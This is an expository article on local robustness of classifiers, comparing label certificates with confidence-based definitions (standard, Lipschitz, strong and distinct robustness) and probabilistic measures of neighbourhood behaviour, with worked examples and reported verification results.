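# Local robustness measured by confidence near an input, and its relation to certified robustness

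## Confidence scores, neighbourhoods and what a certificate states

In machine learning, a classifier is a function that assigns an input, such as a photograph, one label from a fixed list. A classifier is locally robust at a particular input if small changes to that input do not change its label. The topic grew out of the discovery that accurate image classifiers often lack this property, so changes too faint for a person to see can switch the label. Researchers have since developed attacks to find such changes, and certification methods to prove that none exists within a stated distance of the input.

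Such a proof concerns only the label. Most classifiers also give each label a score between 0 and 1, and people read the winning label's score as the classifier's confidence. Two inputs to the same two-class classifier could have neighbourhoods of the same size, with the winning label scoring close to 0.95 everywhere in the first and close to 0.55 everywhere in the second. The label never changes within either neighbourhood, so both inputs qualify for the same certificate, but people may well treat them differently in practice. Penso (2025) notes in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* that low-confidence predictions in medical imaging go to a physician for review, and the second input looks like a candidate for that.

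There are several ways to quantify the difference. One can require the score to stay above a threshold across the whole neighbourhood, require it to change by no more than a set amount there, or average it over sampled neighbours. Some authors, including Detavernier and De Bock (2025) in *Robustness and uncertainty*, perturb the learned model instead of the input. Here the model is fixed and only the input varies.

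### From logits to a label

Let K be the number of classes. For an input x the classifier first computes K raw scores z₁(x), …, z_K(x), the logits, which can be any real numbers. The softmax function then turns them into confidence scores:

p_k(x) = exp(z_k(x)) / (exp(z₁(x)) + … + exp(z_K(x)))

The confidence scores lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. The label is the class with the largest logit, which also has the largest confidence score because the exponential function is increasing.

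The margin is the score of the predicted class minus the highest score of any other class. It can be computed from logits or from confidence scores, and papers do not always make clear which they use. With two classes and a logit margin m, the softmax gives the predicted class a confidence score of p = 1/(1 + e^(−m)). A logit margin of 2 therefore gives confidence scores of 0.881 and 0.119, and a confidence-score margin of 0.762. Both margins are zero at the decision boundary, the set of inputs where two classes tie for the highest score.

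With more than two classes, the logit margin no longer determines the confidence score. With ten classes and a logit margin of 2, the top score can range from 0.451, when the other nine classes tie for second place, to just under 0.881, when eight of those nine have negligible scores. Many certificates use only the logit margin, so translating them into statements about confidence takes extra work.

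### Two things called confidence

Softmax outputs satisfy the axioms of probability, but this does not make them well calibrated (*Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, 2025). Calibration means that the scores match how often the classifier is right: of 100 predictions with a confidence score of 0.8, about 80 should be correct. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) sorted predictions into bins by confidence score and measured the gap between average score and accuracy in each bin. The average of these gaps, weighted by bin size, is the expected calibration error. They found that the deep networks of the time were overconfident, but Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found newer image models underconfident on data like their training data. One of these, ConvNeXt, had a calibration error of 0.094, which fell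 to 0.016 after temperature scaling, which multiplies all logits by a single constant fitted on held-out data. Even perfect calibration is only an average over the inputs that the classifier meets, so it places no constraint on the neighbours of a given input.

Statisticians use "confidence" for something else. A conclusion drawn from random samples can be wrong because the draw was unlucky, and the statistical confidence level, 1 − α, is the probability that it holds. Penso's thesis uses the word both for the network's top softmax score and for the preset level (0.9 in most of the experiments) at which a set of candidate labels has to contain the true one. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes certifiability as the ability to establish robustness "up to a prescribed confidence level", meaning 1 − α, which matters for certificates that rely on random noise. A researcher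 might report, at a statistical confidence level of 0.999, that the classifier's average confidence score near x is at least 0.55. The 0.999 describes the sampling procedure rather than the classifier.

### Neighbourhoods and adversarial examples

Calling an input "nearby" requires a measure of distance. The ℓ2 distance between two inputs is the square root of the sum of squared differences between their entries, and the ℓ∞ distance is the largest absolute difference between entries. The ε-ball around an input x is the set of all inputs x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. The ℓ∞ ball is a cube, in which every pixel can change by up to ε at once. The ℓ2 ball is round, and its limit applies to all the pixels' changes combined, so a large change to one pixel leaves less room for changes to the others.

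Radii under different norms are not comparable. A colour image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, has 3,072 entries. Changing each entry by 2/255, a common ℓ∞ radius, moves the image an ℓ2 distance of about 0.43. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tests a CIFAR-10 network at an ℓ2 radius of 0.141, about a third of that distance.

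An adversarial example is an input inside the ball that the classifier labels differently from the centre. Brau and colleagues trace the idea to two independent findings. Biggio and co-workers showed that an attacker could evade support vector machines and neural networks by solving a minimisation problem, and Szegedy and co-workers found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and coined the name. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, reproduce a dashboard photograph in which turning one pixel green changes the classification from a red traffic light to a green one.

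Label robustness means that every x′ in the ε-ball has the same label as x, so the ball contains no adversarial examples. Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021) call this classification robustness in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*. Like Kwiatkowska and Zhang, they compare the neighbours with the true label, so a misclassified input can never count as robust. Murray compares the neighbours with the classifier's own label at x, which separates robustness from correctness. Murray's convention is more useful here because confidence near an input is also a property of the classifier alone.

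### Proofs and failed attacks

A certificate is a proof that a classifier gives every point in a ball around the input x the same label as x, and the ball's radius is the certified radius. The largest possible certified radius is the distance from x to the decision boundary, which Kwiatkowska and Zhang call the maximal safe radius. Any certified radius is a lower bound on that distance, while the distance from x to any adversarial example is an upper bound.

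In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tested a prototype network for avoiding aircraft collisions with a verifier, a program that tries to settle whether a property holds for every input in a region. For one input, they found adversarial examples at ℓ∞ radii of 0.1, 0.075 and 0.05, and proved that none exists at 0.025 or 0.01. The smallest radius at which an adversarial example exists for that input therefore lies between 0.025 and 0.05. The proof at 0.025 took 609 seconds, while finding the counterexample at 0.05 took 24 seconds.

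A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every query. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, use a narrower definition of completeness, under which the verifier only has to return "true" for every true property. A program that runs an attack and answers "robust" whenever the attack finds nothing is complete under this definition, because the attack cannot find an adversarial example where none exists. The program is not sound, because the attack may miss an adversarial example that does exist, so a failed attack does not prove that the ball contains none. Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, point out that random sampling can support probabilistic guarantees but not absolute ones.

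Verifiers can also be wrong, because a method that is sound in theory can have bugs in its code. *SoundnessBench* (2024) trained 26 networks to misclassify particular hidden points while resisting attack elsewhere, then checked whether verifiers would wrongly certify them as robust. The test exposed bugs in several leading tools, including α,β-CROWN and Marabou.

A claimed adversarial example is much easier to check than a claimed proof, because anyone can run the network on it. The annual verification competition therefore requires that a tool reporting a violation must demonstrate it. A correct answer scores 10 points, "unknown" scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −150. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winner of the regular track, α,β-CROWN, returned 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.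 The organisers marked one of its results as incorrect or missing a valid counterexample. Agate, an unfinished tool that came last, had 955 such results.

An input for which the verifier returns "unknown" has no certificate but may still be robust. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that have a certificate at a given radius. Ladner and colleagues describe a CIFAR-10 network with 83.54% ordinary accuracy and 66.04% certified accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. The verifier had reached no decision on 658 of the 10,000 test images after 1,000 seconds, so the true robust accuracy could be somewhat higher. A companion network for a radius of 8/255 had 57.19% ordinary and 35.49% certified accuracy.

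Two limits apply even to a sound certificate. It establishes that a prediction is stable, which is different from correct: as Brau and colleagues put it, a model that is confidently wrong at x only earns a guarantee that it "remains confidently wrong" nearby. (Strictly, a label certificate guarantees the wrong label and leaves the confidence open.)

The other limit is that most proofs assume the network computes with exact real numbers, whereas deployed networks round. Murray searched for false certificates caused by rounding in three ordinarily trained networks and found them only at radii between roughly 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, far too small to matter in practice. Murray then gave every neuron in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier a large bias, a constant added to the neuron's weighted sum, and gave the output layer a second bias that cancels the first almost completely in exact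 arithmetic. This changed neither the weight matrices nor the certifier's bound on how fast the outputs can change. After the change, 24 of the 9,549 test images certified at ℓ2 radius 0.3 had another image within that distance that the running network labelled differently. Rounding therefore seems a minor concern unless the weights come from an untrusted source.

### The running example

A small classifier makes it possible to compare the measures by hand. It has two classes and is linear, so its logit margin at any input x′ is

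m(x′) = 2 + w · (x′ − x)

where w, the gradient of the margin, has ℓ2 length 4. At x itself the logit margin is 2 and the confidence score is 0.881.

A step of length t directly against w lowers the margin by 4t, and no other direction lowers it faster. The decision boundary is therefore 2/4 = 0.5 away from x in ℓ2 distance. The label stays the same throughout every ball around x of radius below 0.5, and at radius 0.5 the ball contains a single point where the scores tie. The example uses ℓ2 because the ℓ∞ distance would be 2 divided by the sum of the absolute values of w's entries, which the length of w does not determine.

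Deep networks have no such formula. Murray instead uses an upper bound L on how fast the logit margin can change, and certifies x at radius ε when the margin exceeds L · ε. For the linear classifier, L can be exactly 4, so the check succeeds at every radius below 0.5, the distance from x to the decision boundary. With a looser bound of 8, the check would succeed only below 0.25 for the same classifier.

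The example also shows that the confidence score and the certified radius are only loosely related. Multiplying all logits by the same positive number never changes a label, as Mattei and Loureiro (2026) explain in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, but it does change the confidence scores. Halving the logits reduces the margin at x to 1, the gradient length to 2 and the confidence score to 0.731. Doubling them raises the margin to 4, the gradient length to 8 and the confidence score to 0.982. The boundary stays 0.5 away from x in both cases.

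## Requirements on the confidence of every nearby input

Several definitions of robustness restrict the scores inside the ball as well as the label. All are worst-case definitions, so x fails if even one input in the ball breaks the restriction. Each definition restricts either the size of a score or how much it changes.

### Limiting how far the scores move

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), the team behind Reluplex, proposed a limit on movement in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*. Their definition, which later papers call standard robustness, requires that

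|p_k(x′) − p_k(x)| ≤ γ for every class k and every x′ in the ε-ball.

(They use a strict inequality, which matters only for ties.)

Inputs near the decision boundary motivate a limit on score changes. To check label robustness, an engineer has to choose a radius that suits each input. An input deep inside one class's region should keep its label over a long distance, while even a tiny radius may be acceptable for an input between two classes. A limit on score changes suits both kinds of input, because two neighbours on opposite sides of the boundary can have different labels but almost the same scores.

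Ren, Chandrasekar and Murugesan (2019) make the stronger point in *Using Quantifier Elimination to Enhance the Safety Assurance of Deep Neural Networks* that no useful classifier can be label-robust at a fixed radius ε around every input. Any two inputs can be connected by a chain of inputs, each within ε of the next. If every input in the chain is label-robust, the label never changes along it, so the two ends share a label. The classifier then gives the whole input space a single label. Standard robustness doesn't have this consequence, since the scores can change a little at each step and eventually cross.

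Katz and colleagues wanted to check all pairs of nearby inputs in a region, but this requires encoding two copies of the network in one query. Reluplex worked on such queries only for networks with a few dozen nodes, compared with several hundred when one input is fixed. They therefore recommended the version centred on a single x, and left open how to choose the inputs, ε and γ.

They tried it on one of the ACAS Xu networks, which are prototypes for aircraft collision avoidance, at five arbitrary inputs and a radius of 0.018. The table gives each result, followed by the run time in seconds on one machine and on five.

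| Input | γ = 0.01 | γ = 0.02 | γ = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fails (5 / 5) | fails (7,548 / 785) | holds (38,161 / 9,145) |
| 2 | holds (1,272 / 277) | holds (989 / 248) | holds (747 / 191) |
| 3 | holds (460 / 103) | holds (480 / 134) | holds (400 / 93) |
| 4 | fails (17 / 17) | holds (774 / 249) | holds (512 / 132) |
| 5 | holds (1,479 / 333) | holds (1,115 / 259) | holds (934 / 230) |

At input 1, the largest change in any score lies between 0.02 and 0.03. Reluplex refuted the tolerance of 0.01 in five seconds, but on one machine it needed over two hours to refute 0.02 and more than ten hours to prove 0.03. Queries seem to take longer when the tolerance is close to the largest change.

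In this experiment, Katz and colleagues use "confidence" to mean the raw value of an output node. Ren and colleagues explain that the ACAS Xu networks have no softmax and that the chosen advisory is the one with the lowest score. A tolerance of 0.01 is therefore hard to interpret. For one input to one of these networks, Ren and colleagues computed that the "clear of conflict" score changes by at most 0.00000651 within a radius of 0.01. This is about 1,500 times smaller than the tightest tolerance in the table, so that output would easily pass the 0.01 test, whereas at input 1 even a tolerance of 0.02 was too strict.

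Lipschitz robustness ties the permitted change to the distance from x:

‖p(x′) − p(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖x′ − x‖ for every x′ in the ε-ball.

Lipschitz robustness permits a change of at most Lε within the ball, so it implies standard robustness with γ = Lε. The converse is false, because a score that drops by 0.04 within a distance of 0.001 from x and then stays flat satisfies standard robustness with γ = 0.05 over a ball of any size, but satisfies Lipschitz robustness only if L is at least 40.

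### Thresholds on the score

Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019) wanted to train networks to be robust. Their system, *DL2*, translates a logical constraint into a loss, the quantity that training reduces. As Casadio and colleagues explain, label robustness doesn't translate well, because picking the class with the highest score is not a differentiable operation. DL2 uses a threshold instead, and Casadio and colleagues named the result strong classification robustness:

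p_c(x′) > η for every x′ in the ε-ball.

Both papers take c to be the true class, but here c is the class that the classifier predicts at x, following the convention for label robustness.

The usual example of the threshold is η = 0.52. Fischer and colleagues listed this value but wrote the constraint on the logarithm of the score, for numerical stability. The logarithm of a number below 1 is negative, so 0.52 makes sense only as a threshold on the score itself, and Casadio and colleagues read it that way.

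Fischer and colleagues report that at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, training with this constraint raised the share of CIFAR-10 images that satisfy it from 0% to 99.95%, while ordinary accuracy stayed at 92.18%. If c is the true class and η is 0.52, any image x that satisfies the constraint must be classified correctly, because the ball contains x itself and a class that scores above 0.52 is the predicted class. The share of test images that satisfy the constraint therefore cannot exceed the accuracy, so it cannot be 99.95%. Casadio and colleagues also point out that this measure depends on an attack failing to find a violation, so it does not prove that the constraint holds.

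Levy and Katz (2021) use a threshold for the opposite purpose in *RoMA*, a method for estimating how often random perturbations cause errors. Under their "distinct" local robustness, every x′ in the ball must satisfy at least one of two conditions:

label(x′) = label(x), or the highest score at x′ is below η.

Under this definition, a neighbour with the wrong label is harmless if its top score is 20% but harmful if it is 80%. This assumes that a safety-critical system will warn its operator when confidence is as low as 20%, but not when it is 80%. The definition depends on that warning, because a system that acts on the top label whatever its score will take the same action on a wrong label at 20% as at 80%.

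Raising the threshold η makes strong classification robustness harder to satisfy and distinct robustness easier, so "robust at threshold 0.8" is ambiguous unless the paper says which definition it uses.

*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) applies a similar idea to pairs of inputs. Two inputs within ε of each other violate its condition only if both receive high confidence and their classes differ. An earlier, asymmetric condition counts a violation even if only one of the two receives high confidence. The paper describes this as too strict because a change of label often comes with a large drop in confidence. If the scores vary continuously, confidence must drop near the boundary, because the two leading classes tie at the boundary and neither can score above 0.5 there.

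### What implies what

If class c scores above η everywhere in the ball and η is at least 0.5, the other scores sum to less than 0.5 at every point, so the label stays the same. A threshold below 0.5 doesn't guarantee this. With three classes and a threshold of 0.4, c could score 0.45 while another class scores 0.50. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) certifies an input if the lower bound on the top class's score is above 1/2 or above the upper bound on every other class's score. The second condition can certify inputs whose top class scores below 1/2.

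Label robustness guarantees only that the winning score is at least 1/K, because the highest of K scores that sum to 1 is at least their average. A ten-class classifier can keep its label throughout the ball with a winning score barely above 0.1. With two classes, 1/K is 0.5, so label robustness and strong classification robustness at η = 0.5 are equivalent, apart from ties.

Let M be the margin at x between the highest confidence score and the next highest. Moving to x′ can lower the top score by at most γ and raise any other score by at most γ, so the margin at x′ is at least M − 2γ. The label therefore stays the same, as standard robustness requires, if M is greater than 2γ. If every change is strictly less than γ, as Katz and colleagues require, M = 2γ is enough. The factor of 2 cannot be reduced, because with scores of 0.55 and 0.45, a margin of 0.10, lowering the first by 0.05 and raising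 the second by 0.05 produces a tie.

Casadio and colleagues answer "no" to the question of whether limits on change and requirements on the label are related. That is right for most choices of the parameters, but there are links:

- If no score changes by more than γ, the winner's score stays at or above p_c(x) − γ. Standard robustness therefore implies strong classification robustness at every threshold below that value.
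- If c scores above η throughout the ball, its score can vary by less than 1 − η. The other classes share what is left, so theirs also vary by less than 1 − η. At η = 0.52 this allows changes of almost 0.48, which is hardly a restriction. At η = 0.95 it allows less than 0.05.
- If the runner-up's score at x plus γ is below η, no wrong label can reach η in the ball, so standard robustness implies distinct robustness.

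Label robustness implies distinct robustness. The two are equivalent when η is 1/K or less, because the top score is never below 1/K.

The running example has a logit margin of 2 at x and a gradient of length 4. With two classes, a confidence of 0.8 corresponds to a logit margin of ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.386, which the classifier reaches at a distance of (2 − 1.386)/4 = 0.153. Strong classification robustness at η = 0.8 holds up to this radius, and label robustness holds up to 0.5. Distinct robustness at η = 0.8 holds up to 0.847, where the wrong class first reaches a confidence of 0.8. At DL2's threshold of η = 0.52, strong classification robustness holds up to 0.480, so with two classes this threshold requires little more than label robustness.

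### Should a borderline input count as fragile?

Casadio and colleagues illustrate the disagreement with two handwritten digits that a network classifies as a 7, with scores of 85% and 51%. The table assumes two classes and shows whether each definition allows a perturbation to make the stated change in the score of the 7. The tolerance of 0.1 and the separate threshold of 0.8 are illustrative.

| Score of the 7 | Label robustness | Standard, γ = 0.1 | Strong, η = 0.52 | Distinct, η = 0.8 |
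|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% to 83% | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| 85% to 45% | violated | violated | violated | allowed |
| 51% to 91% | allowed | violated | violated | allowed |
| 51% to 49% | violated | allowed | violated | allowed |

Casadio and colleagues think label robustness gets both of the 51% cases wrong. A drop from 51% to 49% is a tiny change in the output, while a jump from 51% to 91% means that a little noise has made the network far more certain than it should be. (Strong classification robustness at 0.52 fails both cases for a duller reason: the unperturbed image is already below the threshold.)

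Whether they are right depends on how the output is used. If a machine acts on the label alone, only the drop to 49% changes what it does, so label robustness gives the right answer in both cases. If a person instead reviews every prediction with a score below 80%, the drop to 49% is harmless because the image goes to review either way. But the jump to 91% lets a doubtful image skip review, and distinct robustness doesn't prevent this because the label never changes. A limit on score changes looks like the better requirement here.

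The requirements can also conflict. If two training images with different labels lie within 2ε of each other, their balls overlap, and an input in the overlap would need both labels. Casadio and colleagues accept that most datasets avoid this, since they give each image a single label and few images are truly ambiguous.

Satellite images are an exception. Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Relaxing Local Robustness*, study EuroSAT, a dataset of small image patches with ten labels such as "highway", "river" and "annual crop". Each patch has only one label, but it can easily show a road crossing a river or running through a field. Their classifier abstains whenever it cannot certify an input at a radius of 0.141. When they required ordinary label robustness, it abstained on 20.4% of test images and on 39% of those labeled "highway".

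Their alternative, relaxed top-K robustness, accepts an input if, for some k up to a fixed limit, the k highest-scoring classes are the same everywhere in the ball, though their order may change. With a limit of three, the abstention rate fell to 7.3%, and the new classifier certified 72% of the highway images that the stricter one had rejected. Many of the certified sets look sensible, such as "highway" with "annual crop" for a road through farmland.

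In a stricter variant, the researcher decides in advance which classes may share a set. The rate was 17.0% when every class could share a set with "highway" and "river", and 15.1% when the two crop classes could also share a set with each other. Much of the improvement under the looser rule must therefore come from other groupings, which a user may not find acceptable.

Leino and Fredrikson argue that it may not matter if an attacker can choose between plausible labels, as long as the attacker cannot cause arbitrary mistakes. That seems reasonable for a land-use survey, but it would be a poor argument for a system that acts differently depending on whether it sees a road or a river.

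### What a verifier could prove

Casadio and colleagues also measured how often the verifier Marabou could prove these properties. They trained four networks on each of two ten-class datasets, one of clothing and the other of German traffic signs. Each network had a single hidden layer of 30 neurons. The baseline used an ordinary loss, and each of the others added one of the robustness conditions to its loss. The table gives the percentage of 200 test images for which Marabou found a proof at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1.

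| Condition in training | Clothing: label | Clothing: standard | Signs: label | Signs: standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Strong classification | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Standard | 2.0 | 65.8 | 3.0 | 24.0 |
| Lipschitz | 34.0 | 100.0 | 4.5 | 97.0 |

Training with the Lipschitz condition worked best by a wide margin, although none of the eight networks satisfied that condition on any image. The parameters partly explain why none did. With L = 10 and a radius of 0.1, the Lipschitz condition allowed a change of at most 1 at the edge of the ball, while the check for standard robustness allowed 10.

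These are changes in raw scores. Marabou could not handle the softmax, so Casadio and colleagues replaced it with a clamp that limits each raw score to between −100 and 100. If the highest score falls by 10 and another rises by 10, they close a gap of 20, which in a two-class softmax corresponds to a confidence of about 0.999999998. A network with small raw scores can therefore pass such a check easily and still change its labels. This probably explains why the Lipschitz-trained clothing network reached 100% on standard robustness but only 34% on label robustness.

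The clamp also makes it hard to judge the networks trained for strong classification robustness, which barely improved on the baseline. A threshold of 0.52 protects the label only if the scores sum to 1, which clamped scores do not. Each percentage comes from a single trained network. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports that certified robustness varies enormously between random seeds, so small differences in the table mean little, though the gap between 1.0% and 100% is harder to attribute to the choice of seed.

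Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025) write in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* that most verification research still concentrates on the label. Limits on how much the output changes also apply to networks that don't output labels. In *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025) trained a controller that steers a seed-shaped glider by shifting its centre of mass, so the controller outputs a single number. They wanted to verify Lipschitz robustness, but neither Marabou nor the interface they used with it had built-in support for properties that compare different outputs of a network, so they built a workaround.

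### The scale of the logits

All the definitions that use a confidence score depend on the scale of the logits, which has no effect on the labels. In the running example at ε = 0.25, the lowest logit margin in the ball is 2 − 4 × 0.25 = 1, so the lowest confidence score is 0.731 and x fails a threshold of η = 0.8. Multiplying all the logits by 3 raises the margin at x to 6 and the gradient length to 12. The lowest margin in the ball is then 3 and the lowest confidence score is 0.953, so x passes.

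Strong classification robustness at η = 0.8 holds up to a radius of 0.384 instead of 0.153. The radius for distinct robustness shrinks from 0.847 to 0.616. As the scale grows, both radii approach 0.5, the distance to the boundary.

The same thing happens with any number of classes. Suppose the predicted class leads every rival by a logit margin of at least μ > 0 throughout the ball. After multiplication by s, each rival's exponential is at most e^(−sμ) times the winner's, so the winning score is at least

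1 / (1 + (K − 1) · e^(−sμ)).

The lower bound on the winning score tends to 1 as the logit scale s grows. With ten classes and a margin of only 0.1, multiplying the logits by 52 lifts the winning score above 0.95 everywhere in the ball. An input that keeps its label throughout the ball, with no ties, will therefore pass any threshold below 1 at a large enough scale. This means a developer can get a good result on strong classification robustness by scaling up the logits.

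Shrinking the logits makes any classifier pass the standard robustness test. As the scale factor s approaches zero, all scores approach 1/K regardless of the input, so every input passes at any tolerance. Inflating the logits can either reduce or increase the largest change in the ball. In the running example, tripling them reduces it from 0.150 to 0.045. For an input only 0.05 from the boundary of the same classifier, tripling them raises it from 0.24 to 0.56.

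A threshold such as 0.8 is thus a poor basis for comparing two networks unless their logit scales are fixed. Within a single two-class network, the score can still rank inputs, because a larger logit margin always gives a higher score. With more classes, rescaling the logits can change even the ranking. For example, suppose that at the worst point in the ball around one ten-class input, the top class leads the nine others, all tied, by a logit margin of 2, which gives a score of 0.451. At the worst point around a second input, the top class leads one class by 1, with the other eight far behind, which gives a score of 0.731. Tripling the logits changes these scores to 0.978 and 0.953, which reverses their order.

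Calibration by temperature scaling uses held-out data to set the multiplier, so the developer can no longer pick a convenient one. This makes thresholds on different networks far more comparable, so anyone who reports a threshold should probably calibrate first.

Calibration doesn't settle what the threshold means inside a ball, however, because the lowest score there belongs to an input selected for being the worst. A calibrated score of 0.731 at that point is no evidence that the label there has a 73.1% chance of being right. The fitted multiplier also depends on the data. Suppose that the running example gets a multiplier of 1 from one hospital's images and 3 from another's, which are cleaner and which the same classifier labels correctly more often. At ε = 0.25 and η = 0.8, x would fail at the first hospital and pass at the second, even though the labels around it are the same.

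## The share of neighbours that keep the label, and their average confidence

An input fails a worst-case requirement whether one neighbour breaks it or nearly all of them do. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, illustrate this with two correctly classified inputs, A and B. The classifier is correct on 99% of A's neighbourhood but only 1% of B's. Both neighbourhoods contain adversarial examples, so neither input is label-robust. However, an attacker would have to search for an error near A, while almost any random perturbation of B produces one.

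Two averages can tell such inputs apart. Let δ be random noise from a chosen distribution and c the class that the classifier predicts at x. Average-case robustness is the share of noisy copies that keep the label:

S(x) = P[label(x + δ) = c]

Mean neighbourhood confidence is the average score that those copies give to class c:

C(x) = E[p_c(x + δ)]

Most recent papers call the share "probabilistic robustness". *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026), which credits the statistical framework to Webb and colleagues, defines it using the logit margin. A neighbour keeps the label if the original class has a higher logit than every other class.

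In the running example, suppose Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25 is added to each entry of the input. The gradient of the logit margin has length 4, so the noise shifts the margin by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation 4 × 0.25 = 1. The margins of the noisy copies have mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and the share of positive ones is Φ(2) = 0.977, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The average confidence over the same margins is about 0.84. This is lower than the 0.881 at x itself because the confidence curve flattens as the margin grows, so lowering the margin reduces confidence by more than raising it by the same amount increases it.

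The scale of the logits affects the mean confidence but not the share. Tripling all the logits raises the mean to 0.96 and leaves the share at 0.977. At very large scales, almost every neighbour scores close to 0 or 1, so the mean approaches the share. The mean also distinguishes an input whose neighbours all keep the label with confidence 0.95 from one whose neighbours all keep it with confidence 0.55, while the share is 1 in both cases.

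A high mean confidence C(x) guarantees that a minimum share of neighbours keep the label. Class c scores at most 0.5 at any neighbour that loses the label, so the share S(x) is at least 2C(x) − 1. In the running example, this bound is 0.68, well below the true share of 0.977.

### What the choice of noise changes

Both averages are defined only once the noise is specified, and the choice of noise can change them drastically. In the running example, the decision boundary is 0.5 away from x, so a ball of radius 0.6 around x extends past it. If the input has two entries, 4% of the ball lies on the wrong side, but if it has 3,072, like a CIFAR-10 image, the fraction is less than 10⁻⁷⁰⁰. Uniform noise in the ball would then practically never reach the wrong side, although the boundary is just as close.

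Gaussian noise isn't confined to a ball. With 3,072 entries and σ = 0.25, its typical ℓ2 length is 0.25 × √3072, or about 13.9, which is nearly 28 times the distance from x to the boundary. Most of the neighbours therefore lie far outside any ball that a label certificate for x could cover. The share of neighbours that keep the label is still 0.977, because only the noise component along w affects the margin.

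For a nearly linear classifier with many inputs, the shape of the noise matters less than its size. Han and colleagues point out that the change in the margin is then a sum of many small independent terms. Such a sum is close to normal whatever the distribution of each term, as long as a few terms don't dominate. Results from *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 229 trained models, are consistent with this. The table gives the average percentage of neighbours that keep the label for a ResNet-18 image classifier on CIFAR-10 at three ℓ∞ radii. Adversarial training here uses adversarial examples that an attack finds as the model trains.

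| Training | Noise | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Uniform | 97.64 | 76.19 | 47.07 |
| Standard | Gaussian | 96.16 | 61.88 | 30.60 |
| Standard | Laplace | 96.04 | 60.98 | 29.79 |
| Adversarial | Uniform | 99.63 | 97.89 | 94.85 |
| Adversarial | Gaussian | 99.48 | 96.68 | 91.54 |
| Adversarial | Laplace | 99.47 | 96.59 | 91.29 |

Gaussian and Laplace noise give almost the same shares, while uniform noise gives much higher shares at the larger radii. This is probably because uniform noise is weaker at the same nominal radius, since uniform noise between −r and r has a standard deviation of only 0.58r.

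The standard model that scored 97.64% also had an accuracy of 0% under AutoAttack, a strong suite of attacks, while the adversarially trained model's accuracy was 46.34%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training, though not designed to raise the share, usually raises it more than methods designed to do so.

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images from 94.85% to 83.83%. The shares don't reflect this loss because they cover only images that the model classifies correctly without noise. Multiplying accuracy by share gives the fraction of the test set that a model classifies correctly both before and after the noise. With uniform noise at radius 0.03, this fraction is 92.6% for the standard model and 83.5% for the adversarially trained one. At radius 0.12, it is 44.6% and 79.5%, respectively. Adversarial training therefore helps against strong random noise, but the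 standard model does better at the smallest radius.

For cases where the noise distribution is unknown, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, propose using the lowest share of neighbours that keep the label across a set of distributions. If the set contains every distribution on the ball, this share is 0 whenever an adversarial example exists, because one of the distributions puts all its probability on that example. A restricted set gives a value between the average and the worst case. They searched over mixtures of Gaussians, adjusting the mixture to make errors more likely. For a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 at an ℓ∞ radius of 16/255, the share was 97.21% under uniform noise, 95.28% under Gaussian noise and 76.29% under the learned mixture.

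The last figure is less conservative than it seems. The search reached 84.17% when the mixture could adapt to each input, but 73.25% when the mixture ignored the input. The adaptable mixtures include those that ignore the input, so their true minimum is at most 73.25%, and the first search missed it. A learned share is therefore only the lowest the optimiser found, and a better optimiser might find a lower one.

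### Noise that differs from input to input

Measurement error is rarely the same for every input. A temperature sensor may be less reliable in extreme heat, and a percentage cannot exceed 100. In *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, Scher and Trügler (2022) therefore use knowledge of the application to give each input its own noise distribution, then compute the share of neighbours drawn from it that keep the label. For example, if a customer objects to being rejected by an insurer's model, the insurer might want to show that slightly different inputs would have led to the same decision.

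They argue that the distance to the nearest adversarial example cannot replace this calculation, for two reasons. The first is that the share of neighbours that keep the label depends on the direction of the noise. In the running example, a standard deviation of 0.5 along w gives a share of Φ(1) = 0.84. If the standard deviation along w is only 0.1, the share exceeds 0.999999 however strong the noise is in other directions. The largest certified radius is the same in both cases.

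The share also depends on the shape of the boundary. If the running example had a second boundary, also 0.5 away and at right angles to the first, the share under the original Gaussian noise would fall to 0.977² = 0.955, because the two crossings are independent. The certified radius would again stay the same.

Scher and Trügler's most realistic test used a network that predicts from ten weather variables whether visibility at Graz airport is below 10 km. The weather data include ten alternative reconstructions for each time step, which they used to estimate how the errors in the variables vary together. Most predictions had a share close to 1 and none fell below 0.5, so no forecast was more likely than not to flip, which could not have been determined from the distance to an adversarial example.

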